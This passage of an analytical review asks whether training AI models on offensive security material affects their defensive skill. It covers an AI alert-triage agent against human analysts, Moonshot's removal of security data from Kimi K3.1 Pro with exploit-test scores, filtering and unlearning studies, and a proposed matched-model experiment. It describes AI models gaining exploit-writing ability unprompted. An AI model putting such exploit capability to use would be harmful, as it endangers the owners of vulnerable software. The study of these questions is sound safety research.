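|---|---|---|
| Attacks recognized | 97.1% | 85–90% |
| Harmless cases dismissed | 73.4% | 70–80% |
| Sensitivity (d′), calculated from these rates | 2.5 | 1.6–2.1 |

The agent looks clearly better, but the human analysts did not judge the same cases. Begimher and colleagues cite only "SOC operational data" for the human range, without saying how many analysts it covers or which alerts they handled. Such data also seem unlikely to give a reliable hit rate, because security teams often never learn about the attacks they missed.

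The agent's figures are also inconsistent. The results for the four types of attack imply that it dismissed about 219 of the 319 harmless cases (69%), which would put it just below the human range.

A different human figure in the same paper makes the agent look worse. Five security engineers labelled the cases, with a second engineer reviewing each label, and agreed on 94.2% of the verdicts. The agent matched the final labels in only 86% to 88% of cases, depending on which of the paper's figures is right. This comparison isn't fair either, because the engineers were checking one another's work and their agreement doesn't show how accurate they were. To compare people with the agent, the researchers would have to give both the same cases without the answers.

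Attacks made up 60% of the cases. At that rate, about 84% of the agent's alarms would be real. If only one case in 100 were an attack, fewer than 4% of the agent's alarms would be real, even with the same hit and false alarm rates.

Other researchers assume a level of human skill. In their simulation, Aljumaily and colleagues assumed that analysts recognize 90% of attacks and wrongly flag 5% of harmless alerts. Having analysts check every alert lowered the simulated detection rate from 98.4% to 88.5%. That result follows from the assumption, since 90% of 98.4% is about 88.5%, and is not evidence of how good real analysts are.

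### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, Moonshot published a direct comparison of a model trained with and without security material. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company had noticed its model getting better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities during training, although nobody had set out to teach it to hack. Moonshot traced this to security-related text in mid-training, a later stage of training on selected material, and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for completing tasks successfully. It removed both from the version it planned to release and kept general coding tasks.

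Moonshot then gave both versions an internal test based on real flaws in software such as the Linux kernel and Node.js. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had up to three attempts to write an exploit that could run any code the attacker chose. According to Antipov (2026), in *Модель Kimi K3.1 Pro научилась ломать Linux без спроса*, the two versions were otherwise built in the same way, and the test had no strict limit on time or the length of the model's output.

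The table combines these results with scores for two other models from Constantin (2026), *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The values in the last column are calculated.

| Model | Score | Tasks solved, if the test had 21 |
|---|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro with the security material | 90.5% | 19 |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival model | 85.7% | 18 |
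| Kimi K3, the previous version | 33.3% | 7 |

The smallest number of tasks that fits all four scores is 21. If the test had 21 tasks, the model solved two fewer after the material was removed, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.66 on Fisher's exact test). A multiple of 21, such as 42 or 63, would also fit the scores and would make the drop more convincing.

The model kept most of its hacking ability. The version with security material scored 57 points more than K3, and the released version kept 48 of those points. Ordinary programming skill, longer chains of work and whatever K3 already knew seem to have been enough for most of the tasks. This is evidence against the third step of the argument, at least for exploitation.

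K3.1 Pro has been exposed to exploits, though. It is a version of K3 with further training, according to the announcement on Kimi, Moonshot's website for its models. K3 could already solve a third of the tasks, and Moonshot's changes would not have erased what it had learned.

The comparison also can't show whether knowledge or practice mattered more, because Moonshot removed text and exercises together. The "security-related" data it removed could include explanations of attacks and advice on defence as well as exploits.

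The biggest gap is that Maier, Constantin and Antipov report no defensive scores for either version, whether for finding flaws in unfamiliar code, judging alerts or repairing vulnerabilities. The exploit test cannot substitute for these because the hint helps the model find the flaw, and every task contains a flaw, so there are no false alarms to count. Maier reports Moonshot's argument that open models help defenders, for instance by letting teams check old software that rarely gets a security review. A defensive score for each version would have shown whether the removal made the model less useful for that work.

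Outsiders can now test one of the two models in this comparison. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that anyone can run the released model. Outsiders would also need the version that kept the security material, but Moonshot removed that material because it did not want to release a model with record hacking ability.

### Other models with security material added or removed

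Extra training on security text can improve a model's results on security tests. Ovadia, Ben Zaken and colleagues (2026) gave two sizes of Qwen, an open model, this training in *MiST*. The smaller model's average score rose by 13.1 percentage points, from about 49% to 62%, and the larger model's rose by 8.6 points, from about 54% to 63%.

Their training text came from records of known flaws, catalogues of attack techniques and countermeasures, detection rules and official guidance. A language model rewrote much of it as textbook chapters, articles, and questions and answers. Most of it described attacks or defences, but some of it gave short procedures for imitating an attacker. MiST is therefore fairly close to a model trained on security knowledge but not on carrying out attacks, although the original Qwen models may already have been trained on plenty of exploit code.

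These gains suggest that security knowledge is useful to models, but they don't show how much of the benefit came from attack material. The average gain might also overstate the practical benefit, because most of the tests were multiple choice. Mink's attack students did better than his defence students on a written test but hardly any better at securing a real machine. One of the models' tests, however, was on detecting vulnerabilities in code, which is closer to a defender's work.

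Researchers who remove offensive knowledge from a model can easily miss damage to its defensive ability. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) describes training a model to answer questions about offensive security badly while still answering general computing questions well. The researchers also checked general knowledge and abilities such as writing code. A model could pass all of those checks and still have become worse at spotting a vulnerability in someone else's program.

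*Deep Ignorance* (2025) provides a better template for an experiment, although its subject is biology. The researchers filtered text related to biological threats out of a model's initial training data. This kept the model from acquiring the dangerous knowledge and made that knowledge hard to add later. They contrast this with work on toxic language, in which harmful training text sometimes made models safer. They hypothesize that filtering works well for suppressing specific knowledge but not for preventing a general kind of behaviour.

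The toxic-language result resembles the belief that defenders should learn to attack, in that exposure to something harmful may help with handling it. Hacking probably involves both specific knowledge and general ability. A filter could remove the details of a particular kernel exploit, but the ability to work out what an unexpected input would do probably comes from ordinary programming. Moonshot's results fit this explanation.

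### An experiment with matched models

Researchers could answer the question directly by training two models from scratch in the same way, with descriptions of attacks in both sets of training data but exploit code in only one. The other set would contain the same amount of ordinary code instead, so that both models had equally long training. A third model could train on the exploits and also practise writing them in an isolated environment, which would separate the effect of reading exploits from that of practice.

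The researchers would need a rule for short examples. They might keep one-line illustrations, such as the SQL injection in a textbook, and remove only complete programs that carry out an attack. To check that the removal had worked, they would have to test whether the filtered model was clearly worse at writing exploits. If it was almost as good, as K3.1 Pro was, finding no loss in defence would be weak evidence about models that cannot attack.

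For code review, the models would judge flawed programs and repaired versions of the same programs. The flaws should have become public after the training data was collected, so that the models could not have memorized them, and should include well-known and unfamiliar types. Every model would get the same instructions. Each model could rate how likely a program is to be flawed from 0 to 100, instead of answering yes or no. The researchers could then compare hit rates at every false alarm rate and check whether the ratings are equally spread for flawed and clean code, which d′ assumes.

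Such a test can be far more precise than anything in the human studies. Suppose the unfiltered model flags 80% of flawed programs and 20% of clean ones, which gives a d′ of 1.68. A fall of 0.2 in d′ would lower its hit rate to about 74% at the same false alarm rate. If the models' errors are independent, the number of programs of each kind needed for an 80% chance of detecting this fall is:

4 × [0.8 × 0.2 / 0.28²] × (2.8 / 0.2)² ≈ 1,600

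Here 0.28 is the height of the bell curve at the threshold, and 2.8 is the number of standard errors that gives an 80% chance of a significant result. Few security professionals would agree to judge 3,200 programs, but a model could do it quickly.

Even if each model judged thousands of programs, researchers would still need to train more than one model of each kind, because chance differences in training could make one model better than another, just as one bad week affected everyone in Mink's defence course. Training several pairs would be expensive, so researchers would probably start with small models. The results might not apply to the largest models, which may be better at working out attacks they have never seen.

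For alerts, the researchers could replay attacks as Begimher and colleagues did, but with far more harmless activity. They would need tens of thousands of harmless alerts to measure a low false alarm rate well, because a detector that wrongly flags one in 2,000 would make only about five such mistakes in 10,000. The human evidence suggests that notes on the organization's normal activity would matter more for alerts than exploit code does. The researchers could test this by giving the models such notes in half of the trials.

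Finally, the researchers should run the code test with and without letting the models run code. If the filtered model did worse only when it could run code, it would still detect flaws as well as before but be worse at confirming them. Developers could then keep exploit code out of a widely available model and give trusted defenders a separate tool to confirm the flaws it finds.
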